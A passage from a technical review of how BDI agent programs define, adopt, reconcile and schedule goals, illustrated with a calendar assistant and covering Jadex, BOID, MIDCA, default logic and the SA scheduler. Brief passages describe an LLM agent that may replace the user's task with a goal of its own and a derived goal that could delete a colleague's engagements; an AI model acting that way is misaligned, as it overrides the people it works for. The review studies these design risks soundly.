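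van Riemsdijk and colleagues object that Jadex treats each type separately and has no general formal definition. Their own construct makes it easier to see that a perform goal is a special case of an achievement goal, or to invent a new type by changing a rule. But the Jadex state machines record more about how a goal ended, which a programmer needs to know when deciding what the agent should do next.

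### Goals outside the mind

An ontology, in computing, is a formal vocabulary that allows different programs to share data about a subject. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, offer one for BDI agents. Their vocabulary links its main terms as follows:

```
belief    -- motivates -->  desire
intention -- fulfils   -->  desire
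intention -- specifies -->  plan
plan      -- addresses -->  goal
```

In this ontology, a goal is a description of what a plan is for, not a mental state like a belief, desire or intention. Zuppiroli and colleagues explicitly contrast this definition with the Jadex model, and it also contradicts the 2008 definition of a goal as a mental attitude. They define goals this way so that several agents can share a goal. Two assistants could refer to the description "the meeting is in every calendar" and make their own plans for it. In the 2008 framework, they would have two separate goals with the same content.

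Much of this disagreement is about what the word "goal" refers to. The 2008 definition combines a description with a commitment to act on it, while the ontology calls only the description a goal and places the commitment in the agent's intention. A goal in the ontology can therefore exist when no agent is pursuing it, but under the 2008 definition it would count only as a specification. The ontology is useful for recording what an agent intended on a certain day and why, but a separate BDI system has to supply the rules for acting on that information.

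There is little evidence yet that the ontology improves reasoning. Zuppiroli and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4o on thirteen cases, with and without the ontology in its prompt. Nine of the cases tested inference, and in two of those the model found inconsistencies only when it had the ontology. One of these was a supposed contradiction between being at work and buying water filters, but people can order water filters while at work.

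### What one definition leaves open

The 2008 framework starts with a list of all the goals the agent may adopt but doesn't specify when the agent should adopt them. A new request from the user can't be added to the list. Jadex does better here, because a programmer can attach a creation condition to a type of goal. When the cleaning robot sees a piece of waste, for example, it creates a goal to remove it.

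The framework also does not ensure that an agent's goals are compatible. Suppose the assistant has one maintenance goal to keep a meeting in this week's calendar and another to keep the week free of meetings. It keeps booking and cancelling the meeting forever. Both reactive maintenance formulas are true of this trace, since the meeting is in the calendar infinitely often and absent infinitely often. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues assume that mer avoids plans that interfere with existing ones, and suggest adding a compatibility test before a goal becomes active. The 2011 framework does not cover consistency. The Jadex robot's programmers worked around the problem by writing "not charging" into the context condition of the patrol goal, and by using a belief that the robot was already cleaning to stop it from creating a second clean-up goal.

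The definition does not cover goals that belong to an organisation, because it ties each goal to the attitude of a single agent. A company may want to keep Fridays free of meetings without giving that goal to any one assistant. Each assistant could have the goal of keeping its own user's Friday free, but someone would still have to divide the company's goal among them and decide what happens when one of them fails. The ontology's shared descriptions would let all the assistants refer to the same goal, but would not determine which of them is responsible for it.

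## How an agent comes to adopt a goal

Most of the calendar assistant's goals so far have come from its user, and most BDI languages are designed for this. According to de Silva and colleagues, a program may start with some goals, and new top-level goals arrive from outside as events. The basic loop has no separate step for deciding whether to adopt a goal.

Whether this is a gap depends on who ought to choose the goals. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* treats goals as a specification of the services an agent must provide, which makes choosing them the designer's job. The range of goals an agent can pursue then indicates its autonomy, so a car that only keeps to its lane is less autonomous than one that can also overtake and handle intersections. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) instead counts generating and refining goals as a key part of autonomy.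 It finds that current AI systems mostly react to prompts, preset objectives or reward functions.

### Adoption rules

The smallest addition to an ordinary BDI language is a rule that states when the agent may adopt a goal. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and colleagues (2005), in *Dynamics of Declarative Goals in Agent Programming*, allow three kinds of condition in such a rule: beliefs, messages from other agents, and abstract goals. An abstract goal is a built-in aim, such as being law-abiding, that an agent can approach only through concrete goals, such as staying under the speed limit. The assistant might have these two rules, with B again standing for belief:

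```
requested(user, booked(M)),  B project_open(M)   =>  adopt  booked(M)
considerate,                 B ill(P)            =>  adopt  meetings_moved(P)
```

A rule of this kind has two possible meanings. Under the first, applying the rule puts the goal into the agent's store, where it stays even if the condition later becomes false. Under the second, the rule stores nothing, and the agent has the goal whenever the condition is true and the agent does not believe the goal has been achieved. Suppose two colleagues keep switching the project's status between open and closed. Under the first meaning, the assistant carries on booking the meeting. Under the second, it adopts or drops the goal at every switch, a risk that van Riemsdijk and colleagues acknowledge.

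An agent's goals can also lead it to adopt further goals. For example, an agent in Utrecht wants to be in New York, and has one plan for getting from Utrecht to Schiphol airport and another for flying from Schiphol to New York. It can't use the second plan yet, and it has no reason to use the first until it adopts the goal of being at Schiphol. A programmer can write a rule that makes the agent adopt this intermediate goal, or "landmark". The agent can also derive the goal from its plans. If a plan would achieve one of the agent's goals but requires a condition that the agent does not believe to be true, the agent adopts that condition as a goal.

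With handwritten rules, a designer can see every goal that the rules could add, and can prevent a goal by leaving out any rule that would produce it. Deriving landmarks from plans gives the designer less control. If a plan for booking the meeting requires Ben to be free at ten, "Ben is free at ten" can become a goal, and the plan library may contain a plan that achieves it by deleting Ben's engagements. The rules also do not check a new goal against existing ones, which van Riemsdijk and colleagues left for later work.

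### BOID and the order of priority

An adoption rule can mention an obligation, but it does not determine what happens when the obligation clashes with a desire. Broersen, Dastani and colleagues designed the BOID architecture mainly to handle such clashes, and introduced it in *The BOID Architecture* (2001). BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Each component is a set of if-then rules, and a priority order settles conflicts between the components' outputs.

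Suppose the user wants a project meeting, the only hour that everyone shares is on Friday, and the company keeps Fridays free of meetings:

```
B1  always                                 ->  the only shared hour is on Friday
D1  the only shared hour is on Friday      ->  meeting on Friday
D2  no meeting on Friday                   ->  meeting next week
O1  always                                 ->  no meeting on Friday
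O2  meeting on Friday                      ->  department head has notice
```

The assistant starts with an empty set of conclusions. It applies the highest-priority rule whose condition is true and whose conclusion does not contradict the set, adds that conclusion, and starts again from the top. It stops when no rule adds a new conclusion. Beliefs come first in both priority orders below, and there are no intentions yet.

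| Step | Desires before obligations | Obligations before desires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 adds "the only shared hour is on Friday" | B1 adds the same |
| 2 | D1 adds "meeting on Friday" | O1 adds "no meeting on Friday" |
| 3 | O1 would contradict this, so the assistant skips it. O2 adds "department head has notice" | D1 would contradict this, so the assistant skips it. D2 adds "meeting next week" |
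| Goals | Meet on Friday and notify the department head | Keep Friday free and meet next week |

The rules are the same in both columns, so the order alone accounts for the difference in behaviour. Researchers call an agent with the first order selfish and one with the second social. An agent is stable if its intentions outrank its desires. *The role of goals in belief selection* illustrates stability with someone who would like a nap but stays awake because they intend to catch a plane.

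If obligations outrank desires, a designer can add a single obligation to block every desire that contradicts it, including desires that nobody anticipated. But a trivial obligation then also overrides an urgent desire that conflicts with it, unless the designer ranks individual rules as well.

Ranking can also miss a conflict that depends on a belief. If D1 produced only "meeting this week", the social assistant would accept it alongside "no meeting on Friday", since the two conflict only because of the belief that the only shared hour is on Friday. BOID needs its feedback loops for cases like this, because they let the agent consider all the effects of an action before committing to it.

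A later rule-based account, *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal* (2015), ranks alternative outcomes directly. The assistant would have one list with Friday first and next week second, and would settle for a less preferred outcome if a norm required it. The fallback is then part of the original preference, so the programmer does not need a separate rule such as D2. De Silva and colleagues leave architectures with obligations out of their survey because Bratman's account does not include obligation as an attitude.

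### From desire to intention by way of beliefs

In BOID a desire becomes a goal if nothing of higher priority contradicts it. The theory of Cristiano Castelfranchi and Fabio Paglieri, published in full in 2007, is much more demanding, because suitable beliefs must support a goal at every stage between desire and action. *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics* (Paglieri and Castelfranchi 2006) sets out four stages, shown here for the goal "the project meeting is in every calendar".

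| Stage | Beliefs involved | The assistant's case | Goal afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | *Motivating*: a trigger linked to the goal in advance, or a condition built into the goal | The deadline has slipped, and the user wants a meeting whenever that happens | Active (a desire) |
| Evaluation | *Assessment*: the goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible | It believes none of these | Pursuable |
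| Deliberation | *Cost*, *incompatibility* and *preference* (value and urgency) | Asking Ben to move is cheap. A product demonstration needs the same hour, but the meeting is more urgent | Chosen |
| Checking | *Precondition* and *means-end*: the agent lacks the skill or the opportunity, or knows an action that would work | It can write to every calendar, and believes that doing so will book the meeting | Executive |

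Goals can be incompatible in three ways. They can compete for a resource, as when a meeting and a demonstration need the same hour. They can contradict each other, as do holding a meeting this week and having a week without meetings. They can also be two means to the same end, as a meeting and a conference call might be, so that pursuing both would be superfluous.

A chosen goal is not yet an intention, because an intention also involves doing something. For a desired result p and an action A, Paglieri and Castelfranchi define:

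```
intention for the future   =  chosen goal p  +  chosen goal to do A     +  belief that A is a means to p
intention for the present  =  chosen goal p  +  executive goal to do A  +  belief that A is a means to p
```

Bratman treats intention as a basic state alongside belief and desire. This definition instead builds intention from goals and beliefs, so a designer can ask where an intention came from and at which stage the agent rejected a goal. If the assistant never books the meeting, the designer can look for the belief responsible.

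Most of the tests require only that the agent lack a belief that would block the goal, such as that the meeting is impossible. Rao and Georgeff's weak realism is similar. Many goals will therefore pass the tests if the agent knows very little. A designer who wants a cautious agent would have to require positive evidence, for example that the calendar server is working. Because of these tests, anyone who can change the agent's beliefs can also change its goals. For example, a forged message saying that the meeting is already booked would stop the assistant at evaluation.

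Paglieri and Castelfranchi are unsure whether the order of the stages is right. Planning may have to come before deliberation, because it is hard to see how the assistant could estimate the effort of booking a meeting without knowing roughly how to do it. They also ask what role emotion plays in activating goals. In the later *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, Castelfranchi argues that an intention need not originate in a desire, since desires are only one kind of goal. This allows for goals that begin as requests or duties. Paglieri and Castelfranchi offer the theory as a conceptual analysis and do not test it on a working agent.

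### Goals from failed expectations

In all three designs, an agent adopts a goal only when a condition that someone has already linked to that goal is met. Goal reasoning systems also form goals when something unexpected happens. A typical one compares what it observes with what it expected, looks for an explanation of any difference, and forms a goal that addresses the cause.

Suppose the assistant books the meeting, and the next morning the entry has disappeared from three calendars. With a maintenance goal, the assistant would book the meeting again. With goal reasoning, it would first try to explain the loss, and the explanation would shape its new goal. It might seek to have the server repaired if it blames a fault there, or to stop a colleague it believes has been deleting entries, and the designer may not have anticipated either goal.

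Many surprises don't call for a goal. *Toward Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues) defines an anomaly as any mismatch between the expected and observed states, and a problem as an anomaly that the agent needs to address. If Ben moves his lunch to an hour that affects no meeting, the assistant should notice the change but do nothing.

MIDCA, the metacognitive integrated dual-cycle architecture, applies this method both to the world and to its own reasoning. One cycle perceives the world, interprets it, plans and acts. A second cycle monitors a record of the first. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (2025), a systematic review, describes a process that uses little computation to look for anomalies and a more demanding one that investigates only after the first process finds one.

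In *Computational Metacognition* (2021), Cox, Mohammad and colleagues tested MIDCA on a simulated gardener that has to kill invasive plants with herbicide while preserving native ones. The gardener does not know that herbicide also kills plants in neighbouring squares.

1. It sprays an invasive plant, and a native plant next to it dies. This contradicts its expectation that the native plant would survive.
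2. The first cycle looks for an explanation and finds none.
3. The second cycle expected an explanation, so it now has a failure of its own to explain. The gardener had just sprayed and no other agent was nearby, so it concludes that its knowledge of spraying is incomplete.
4. It forms a new goal, to learn how spraying works.
5. A learning program derives a rule from the failed plans, for instance that spraying one square also affects the square to the north. The gardener adds this to its description of the action and uses it in later plans.

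The garden was part of a ten-by-ten grid. Cox and colleagues ran 100 random trials for each number of goals from 1 to 20, first with native and invasive plants in a ratio of 75 to 25, then at 60 to 40. In both experiments the learning gardener achieved a larger share of its goals than a standard planner. The gap was smaller at 60 to 40, where fewer invasive plants had native neighbours. Some goals were impossible even with a perfect description of spraying, because the gardener could not kill certain invasive plants without also killing a native one.

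The experiment shows that an agent can go from surprise to a new goal to better plans, but not that forming the goal caused the improvement. The standard planner neither learned nor reasoned about its goals, while the other gardener could do both and could also reject harmful goals. A program that automatically corrected its description of any action that went wrong might have done just as well without adopting a goal to learn. Cox and colleagues see a problem with using an agent that learns without metacognition as a comparison, because they regard deliberate learning as itself metacognitive.

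The explanation determines the goal, so a wrong explanation can produce a wrong goal. Cox and colleagues note that if the gardener had seen another gardener spraying the native plant, it could have formed the goal of stopping that gardener. A designer can restrict which expectations the agent checks and which explanations it may use, but this is less direct than removing a goal from a list.

### Goals delegated by other agents

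If a MIDCA agent predicts, before planning, that it lacks the resources for all its goals, it can also suspend some and look for another agent to take them over. It has to find a suitable candidate, make the request, explain why it needs help and negotiate. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) had also described delegation from the requesting agent's side, where an agent that wants to use the resources of others depends on their adopting its goals.

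The agent that receives the request needs a basis for accepting or refusing it. Castelfranchi and colleagues propose that an agent adopts another's goal only if it believes that doing so serves a goal it already has, a principle summarised in *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015). If Ben's assistant asks for the meeting to start at eleven, the user's assistant may agree because it wants Ben to attend. It would refuse a request to hand over the user's whole diary, which serves none of its goals. The protection depends on what those goals are, since an assistant with the standing goal of being helpful to everyone could justify accepting almost any request.

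The principle also can't explain an agent's first goals, since it requires the agent to have some already. Giovanni Pezzulo and Castelfranchi suggest that goals form when an agent evaluates real or imagined situations against its drives. But in a program, the designer has to supply the drives, just as the designer has to write the adoption rules, the BOID ranking, the triggers and the expectations. The practical issue is how much the goals an agent forms can differ from what its designer supplied.

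### How far a new goal may depart from the old one

Two recent systems differ in how closely an agent's goals must follow the user's instruction. *NavHarness* (2026) describes a navigation agent that works on one local goal at a time and pairs each goal with the visual evidence that would confirm its completion. For example, if the agent is told to go to a yellow chair and turn left but comes upon a staircase instead, it forms a corrective goal of returning to the corridor and then resumes the route. The original instruction constrains every corrective goal, and the agent may not mark the unfinished stage as complete. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025), by contrast, an agent built on a language model generates a goal after reading the user's request and before starting work. This goal may refine, modify or entirely replace the user's task.

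Between these extremes, a designer could limit how much a new goal may differ from the original. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (2026) criticises work on goal-driven autonomy, the branch of goal reasoning that forms goals from surprises, for not explicitly comparing alternative goals. In its example, a truck uses more fuel than expected and could either deliver one of its two packages or unload both somewhere else. The paper describes a method that scores a replacement goal by its distance from the original, its consistency with the actions already taken and the cost of achieving it. If the assistant used this method, a meeting next week would score better than a written report in place of the meeting, provided the distance measure reflected what the user cared about.

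None of this helps an agent that doesn't respond to a surprise. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, planted complete solutions in the environments of language-model agents. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the agents discovered the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, in over 90% of attempts they saw documentation for a command that returned the complete solution, but they used the command in fewer than 7%. Ignoring a planted answer is not always a mistake, so these figures are an imperfect measure of whether an agent can respond to surprises. But they suggest that reading an unexpected fact is often not enough to change what such an agent pursues. MIDCA explicitly compares what it observes with what it expects, but it can do this only where it has an expectation.

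A fair test of the rival designs would run the same assistant under each one, with the same requests, company rules and surprises. It would count the goals the assistant adopted that the user would have refused, and the useful goals it never adopted. Adoption rules should produce few unwanted goals where the designer can foresee most situations, and goal reasoning should miss few useful goals where surprises are common. To be worth having, BOID's ranking should prevent unwanted goals in conflicts that no specific rule covers. The belief tests would justify their complexity if removing one of them made the assistant adopt more goals that it later had to abandon.

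## Whether an agent may hold conflicting goals, and how it handles them

The user asks the calendar assistant to give Ben access to the budget file and add his comments, and also to remove his access and archive the file. No single state satisfies both requests, but the assistant can satisfy one and then the other. GOAL therefore lets the assistant have both goals without giving it the goal of achieving both at once.

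Rao and Georgeff require an agent's goals to be consistent, but their logic can still represent these two requests if each includes the words "at some time", because a single course of events can contain both states. It cannot represent the goal of having a meeting this week together with the goal of having no meetings this week. GOAL would accept even that pair, although the assistant could never achieve both.

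Researchers usually illustrate the difference with the goals p and ¬p. A GOAL agent can hold both only while it does not know whether p is true, because it deletes any goal it believes it has achieved.

### Three definitions of having a goal

Conflicting goals are a problem for logicians because a contradiction implies every statement. If the assistant drew conclusions from all its goals together, two conflicting ones would give it every possible goal, including burning down the office. van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer (2009), in *Goals in Conflict*, address this with propositional logic for unconditional goals and default logic for conditional ones. A chapter with the same title in van Riemsdijk's thesis, *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006), compares three definitions for unconditional goals. Here γ is the set of goals the agent has stored, and ⊨ means "implies":

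```
Basic               φ is a goal if  γ ⊨ φ                               (γ must be consistent)
GOAL                φ is a goal if  φ′ ⊨ φ  for some φ′ in γ            (each φ′ must be consistent)
Consistent subset   φ is a goal if  γ′ ⊨ φ  for some consistent γ′ ⊆ γ
```

The table applies them to the budget file, leaving aside what the assistant already believes.

| Stored goals | Possible goal | Basic | GOAL | Consistent subset |
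|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open; up to date | Open and up to date | Yes | No | Yes |
| Open; up to date; not open | Open and up to date | Not allowed | No | Yes |
| Open; up to date; not open | Open, and separately not open | Not allowed | Yes | Yes |
| Open; up to date; not open | Open and not open at once | Not allowed | No | No |

Van Riemsdijk proposed the consistent-subset definition. It lets the assistant use a single plan that both updates the file and opens it, if the library contains one, to achieve its two separate goals. Under GOAL's definition, that plan's goal never matches because no single stored goal implies it. However, the combined goal requires both conditions to hold at the same time, which the user may not care about. The assistant can therefore pursue the combined goal when a suitable plan is available, but may still achieve its parts separately.

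Van Riemsdijk still lets an agent add an intention only if the intention's goal is consistent with the goals of all its current intentions, a rule much like Bratman's filter. The assistant can store both "open" and "not open" but can pursue only one of them at a time. This removes most of the disagreement with Rao and Georgeff, who object to pursuing incompatible futures. Van Riemsdijk concedes that one could call the stored items desires, but keeps the word "goals" because agent programmers use it.

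None of these definitions determines which of two conflicting goals to pursue first. Thangarajah, Padgham and Harland (2002), in *Representation and Reasoning for Goals in BDI Agents*, settle this with an order of preference over sets of goals. They restrict goals to a simple class, and in their experiments checking consistency did not add significant overhead. Khan and Lespérance, in *Logical Foundations for a Rational BDI Agent Programming Language*, give goals priorities and keep the agent's plans and chosen goals all consistent with one another.

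### Conditional goals

Rules for adopting goals can also conflict. In one of van Riemsdijk's examples, one rule gives an agent the goal of taking the bus if it believes it is raining, and another gives it the goal of not taking the bus if it wants to be on time. An agent that believes it is raining and wants to be on time has a reason to adopt each goal.

Default logic handles such clashes much as BOID does, by adding a conclusion only if it is consistent with the others, but it has no priority order. Applying the rules until no more apply produces a set called an extension. The rainy-day example has two extensions. Both include the goal of being on time, but one includes taking the bus and the other includes not taking it. Default logic doesn't choose between them, and van Riemsdijk suggests that the agent could pick one and give it to a planner.

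A rule may also depend on the absence of a goal, which lets a programmer separate goals that do not contradict each other:

```
thirsty, and no goal of having tea      =>  goal: have coffee
thirsty, and no goal of having coffee   =>  goal: have tea
```

If the agent applies the upper rule first, it adopts the goal of having coffee, and the lower rule no longer applies. If it starts with the lower rule, it adopts the goal of having tea instead. No extension contains both goals.

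The agent must test all its goals against the same extension. Suppose a third rule gives it the goal of fetching a tray if it has the goals of tea and coffee. If a goal counted whenever it was in some extension, the agent would have both goals but never the goal of fetching a tray, because no extension contains both drinks. Van Riemsdijk proves that this cannot happen with a single extension, because a rule's conclusion is a goal whenever the rule's conditions are true in that extension and the conclusion is consistent with it.

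The consistency check on intentions is too weak for such rules. Tea and coffee do not contradict each other, so an agent could intend coffee from one extension and then tea from the other. Van Riemsdijk finds the check unsatisfactory for conditional goals and proposes a replacement, but some problems remain open.

### Conflicts that the goals do not reveal

A check on descriptions finds only conflicts of content. It misses competition for resources, and cases in which the plan for one goal undoes something that another needs:

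| Kind of conflict | Example | What the agent must compare |
|---|---|---|
| Content | A meeting this week, and a week without meetings | The descriptions of the goals |
| Resources | A meeting and a client visit that share a budget | What their plans use |
| Effects | A day at a remote site, and a meeting at the office that day | What each plan changes and what the other needs |

Winikoff observes in *An Integrated Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that most agent platforms cannot detect when two goals interact, so an agent pursuing one goal may interfere with another of its own.

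The simplest remedy is for the programmer to declare which goals conflict. *Conflicting Goals in Agent-Oriented Programming* (2016) covers how to specify these conflicts and handle them while the agent runs. Declared conflicts need safeguards, as *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (2016) shows. Its architecture gives each goal a list of compatible goals. The agent adds a goal to its intentions only if the goal is compatible with all of them, and it never removes its last intention. If the assistant's only intention is to arrange a demonstration, and the project meeting is incompatible with that, the meeting can wait indefinitely. Even as its desire for the meeting grows, the assistant goes on pursuing the demonstration, however little progress it makes, so the architecture needs a further rule for this case.

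Winikoff and colleagues propose attaching a set of requirements to each goal: the resources it needs, the conditions that must hold before the agent starts pursuing it, and the "in-conditions" that must hold throughout. Goal G1 interferes with an in-condition c of goal G2 if both goals are active and the effects of G1 imply that c is false. The agent can then suspend one of the goals or, in extreme cases, drop it. If G1 has destroyed a condition that G2 needs before it can start, the agent can also adopt a new goal to restore it. Winikoff and colleagues also want agents to notice when goals can help each other, so that an agent could schedule two meetings at the same remote site back to back. They only outline this proposal and do not test it.

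### A budget of ten

Suppose the assistant has a budget of $1,000. It can hold the project meeting in a small room for $400 or a large one for $700. It can send the user to a client by train for $300 or by plane for $600.

| | Train (3) | Plane (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Small room (4) | 7: fits | 10: fits |
| Large room (7) | 10: fits | 13: too much |

Three of the four combinations fit the budget, so the assistant can pursue both goals if it avoids taking the large room and the plane together. It can work this out from the lowest and highest cost of each goal, without listing the combinations. The lowest total is 4 + 3 = 7, which is within the budget of 10, so the conflict is avoidable. The highest is 7 + 6 = 13, which exceeds the budget, so the assistant must choose its plans carefully. If the lowest total had exceeded 10, it would have had to give up or postpone a goal. If the highest had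 been 10 or less, it could have chosen any plans. The assistant updates these figures after each choice. For example, once it has paid for the large room, it can afford only the train.

These figures assume that every plan works. If the small room becomes unavailable after the assistant has paid for it, switching to the large room brings the cost of the meeting alone to 11. A cautious upper estimate would therefore add up the costs of all the plans the assistant might try. Unlike money, a resource such as a meeting room becomes available again after use, so an agent with two goals that need the same room may only have to pursue them at different times.

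### Protecting a condition until it is needed

The order of steps matters when one step creates a condition for a later one. Suppose Ben's engagement on Tuesday at ten blocks the project meeting, and the next free hour is on Wednesday. The assistant has three steps to take for two goals:

```
A1  get Ben to move his engagement               creates "Tuesday at ten is free"
A2  enter the meeting on Tuesday at ten          needs   "Tuesday at ten is free"
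B   enter the demonstration in the first free hour
```

If B comes before A1, both goals succeed, with the demonstration on Wednesday and the meeting on Tuesday. Both also succeed if B comes after A2. But in the order A1, B, A2, the demonstration takes the hour that Ben has just freed, and the assistant cannot schedule the meeting. An agent that takes one step of each intention in turn, as Jason does by default, can easily produce this order.

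Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff (2003), in *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents*, prevent such interference with summaries of what goals need and what they change. The agent works the summaries out from the bottom of the goal-plan tree. It combines the needs and effects of a plan's steps into a summary of the plan, then combines the alternative plans into a summary of the goal. An effect is definite if every plan for the goal has it, and possible if only some do:

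```
GOAL  the demonstration is in the calendar
 |      definite effect:  the first free hour is gone
 |      possible effect:  the meeting room is gone
 |
 +-- PLAN 1  in person    uses the first free hour and the meeting room
 +-- PLAN 2  by video     uses the first free hour
```

After completing A1, the assistant protects the condition "Tuesday at ten is free" until it completes A2. Before pursuing another goal, it compares that goal's summary with the protected conditions. The new goal may be certain to be safe, certain to cause a conflict, or uncertain because only some of its plans would cause one. If the assistant cannot pursue the goal safely, it waits. Here, it postpones the demonstration until the meeting is in the calendar.

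The agent can compute most of this before it starts and update the summaries as it runs. But in the worst case the summaries grow exponentially with the number of goals and plans. In *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*, Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) avoid the summaries by translating the tree into a Petri net, a standard model of concurrent processes.

Summaries also treat each plan as a block, which can hide a way to complete both plans. *Action-Level Intention Selection for BDI Agents* (Yao and Logan, 2016) gives the example of a Mars rover that starts at the right spot to sample a rock, with an image in its data buffer. To test the rock, the rover collects a sample, which it must do from that spot, and then analyses it, which overwrites the buffer. To upload the image, it compresses the image, which must still be in the buffer, and then transmits the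 result, which requires turning away from the rock.

| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Collect, analyse, compress, transmit | Fails: the analysis has overwritten the image |
| Compress, transmit, collect, analyse | Fails: the rover has turned away from the rock |
| Collect and compress in either order, then analyse and transmit in either order | Both goals succeed |

Of the six possible orders, the four that mix the plans succeed. The other two finish one plan before starting the other and fail, so a scheduler that only orders whole plans can never achieve both goals.

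### Choosing steps by simulated runs

Checking every order is impossible for larger sets of goals. Ten intentions of fifteen steps each can interleave in more than 10¹⁴¹ ways, even after the agent has chosen all its plans. Yao and Logan's scheduler, SA, samples them using Monte Carlo tree search, a method that estimates the value of a move by playing out many random continuations. It builds a tree of possible next steps by repeating this procedure:

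1. It follows the branches of the tree to a promising end point, balancing good results so far against branches that it has seldom tried.
2. It adds every step that some intention could take next, and picks one of these at random.
3. It simulates ten runs from there. In each run it keeps choosing executable steps at random until it has achieved every goal or can go no further.
4. It keeps the best run, judged by the number of goals achieved and then by fairness, meaning how evenly the goals share the waiting time.
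5. It records this score on every branch that led to the end point.

After a hundred rounds, the agent takes the step with the best score. If its environment changes often, SA also prioritizes intentions with low coverage, which have applicable plans in only a few possible situations. These are the most likely to become impossible if the agent waits.

SA makes some decisions that programmers would otherwise make, such as which plan to use for a subgoal. But it requires programmers to specify the conditions and effects of every action. GOAL already requires this, but Jason does not.

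Yao and Logan compared SA with three other methods in a world that changed only through the agent's own actions. "First in, first out" finishes one intention before starting the next, "round robin" takes steps from each in turn, and the third method uses summaries. The first three rows give averages over 50 random sets of ten goals. The plans for these goals shared 20 yes-or-no conditions, and earlier steps had to establish the conditions for later plans. The last row is for a simulated lift with ten passenger requests. The numbers in brackets are the variance in the time each goal took. For the random tests, Yao and Logan report this variance only when a method achieved more than eight goals.

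| Test | First in, first out | Round robin | Summaries | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plans for every goal | 10 (1,856) | 2.8 | 9.7 (373) | 10 (19) |
| A 75% chance that a goal has only one plan | 7.4 | 2.1 | 8.5 (489) | 10 (28) |
| The same, with five actions per plan instead of three | 6.5 | 1.3 | 8.3 (874) | 10 (66) |
| Lift, all requests at the start | 10 (123) | 1.1 | 10 (33) | 10 (28) |

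Round robin does badly because it leaves many points at which one intention can interfere with another. These results probably overstate the danger in ordinary programs, because the random plans draw on such a small shared set of conditions that they conflict constantly, and because Yao and Logan did not combine round robin with the kind of failure handling CANPLAN2 has.

In a second set of tests, the environment also changed by itself, and SA was compared mainly with two methods that always favour the intention with the lowest coverage. With two plans for every goal and a change about every five cycles, SA achieved 9.8 goals and the better of the two methods achieved 9.5. With nearly two changes per cycle, the figures were 9.1 and 8.6, while first in, first out fell to 3.3. Yao and Logan did not include summaries in these tests, so the results do not show how well summaries work in a changing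 environment.

SA needed 35 milliseconds to find a complete order for ten goals and 150 actions. If nothing unexpected happens, the agent can follow that order to the end, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds per cycle. Whenever its beliefs change, it has to search again from scratch.

### When summaries are enough

In the lift test, the most realistic of these, agents using summaries achieved every goal with almost the same fairness as SA. They also achieved all ten goals in the random tests when earlier steps established only a third of the plans' conditions. Search helps little if conflicts are few and an agent can avoid them by delaying one goal until another no longer needs a condition. The budget example doesn't require search either, since addition is enough. Search is worth the computing time when the agent has few alternative plans, when long plans leave conditions open to interference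 for many steps, or when the solution requires mixing steps from different plans, as with the rover. A delay of 35 milliseconds is negligible for a calendar assistant but could be too long for a robot whose beliefs change a hundred times a second.

The two methods can also be combined. In *Intention Progression using Quantitative Summary Information* (2021), Yao, Alechina and colleagues run simulations before the agent starts and store the results as numerical summaries that guide the search. They report that this can greatly reduce the number of simulations needed while the agent is running.

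Other work has removed some of SA's assumptions. *Intention Progression Under Uncertainty* (2020) presents a scheduler for agents that are unsure whether a condition holds, and reports that the scheduler can achieve their goals even when the uncertainty is large. *Multi-Agent Intention Recognition and Progression* (Dann, Yao and colleagues, 2023) adds a way to infer what other agents are pursuing, which would help if Ben's assistant wanted the same free hour. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (2024) extends scheduling to several goals that each combine reaching a condition with maintaining one, such as booking a meeting and then keeping everyone available. Its method doesn't use goal-plan trees, so a programmer can mix handwritten plans with behaviour the agent has learned by trial and error.

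These schedulers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own tests and the best outcome depends on the application. Logan and colleagues called for a public contest in 2017, and *The Intention Progression Competition* (Castle-Green, Dewfall and Logan, 2020) describes one. Common test problems would be especially useful if they came from real plan libraries, since how much search helps depends heavily on how often plans conflict.

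### Committing to a run instead of a set of goals

SA assumes that all goals are equally important and that achieving more of them is better. *A Computationally Grounded Model for Goal Processing in BDI Agents* (Leask, Alechina and Logan, 2018) replaces this with a general order of preference over complete runs. In its model, GROVE, a run interleaves steps for some or all of the agent's goals so that no step destroys a condition that a later one needs. The agent takes the next step of a run that it can execute from its present situation and to which it prefers no other run.

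An agent can therefore act rationally before deciding which goals it will achieve. Suppose the assistant must send an agenda, after which Tuesday has room for either a long project meeting or two short calls, and the user likes both outcomes equally.

| Point in the run | Runs still open | What the assistant has settled |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Agenda, then meeting; agenda, then two calls | It will send the agenda |
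| After sending the agenda | Meeting; two calls | Nothing further |
| After asking Ben to make room for the meeting | Meeting | It will hold the meeting |

At the start, the assistant is not committed to either the meeting or the calls. Its choice narrows as it acts, and it achieves a different number of goals in each of the two runs. In most BDI designs, the agent first commits to its top-level goals and then finds the means to achieve them. In GROVE, the agent commits to both top-level goals and subgoals as it proceeds.

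The agent updates its beliefs and goals on every cycle and works out the preferred runs again. If the user cancels the meeting, the assistant turns to the calls. To see how its past actions fit the new plan, it removes the steps that served the meeting from its record. It must remove as few steps as possible so that it does not repeat useful work. The assistant keeps a goal it cannot currently achieve, in case circumstances change.

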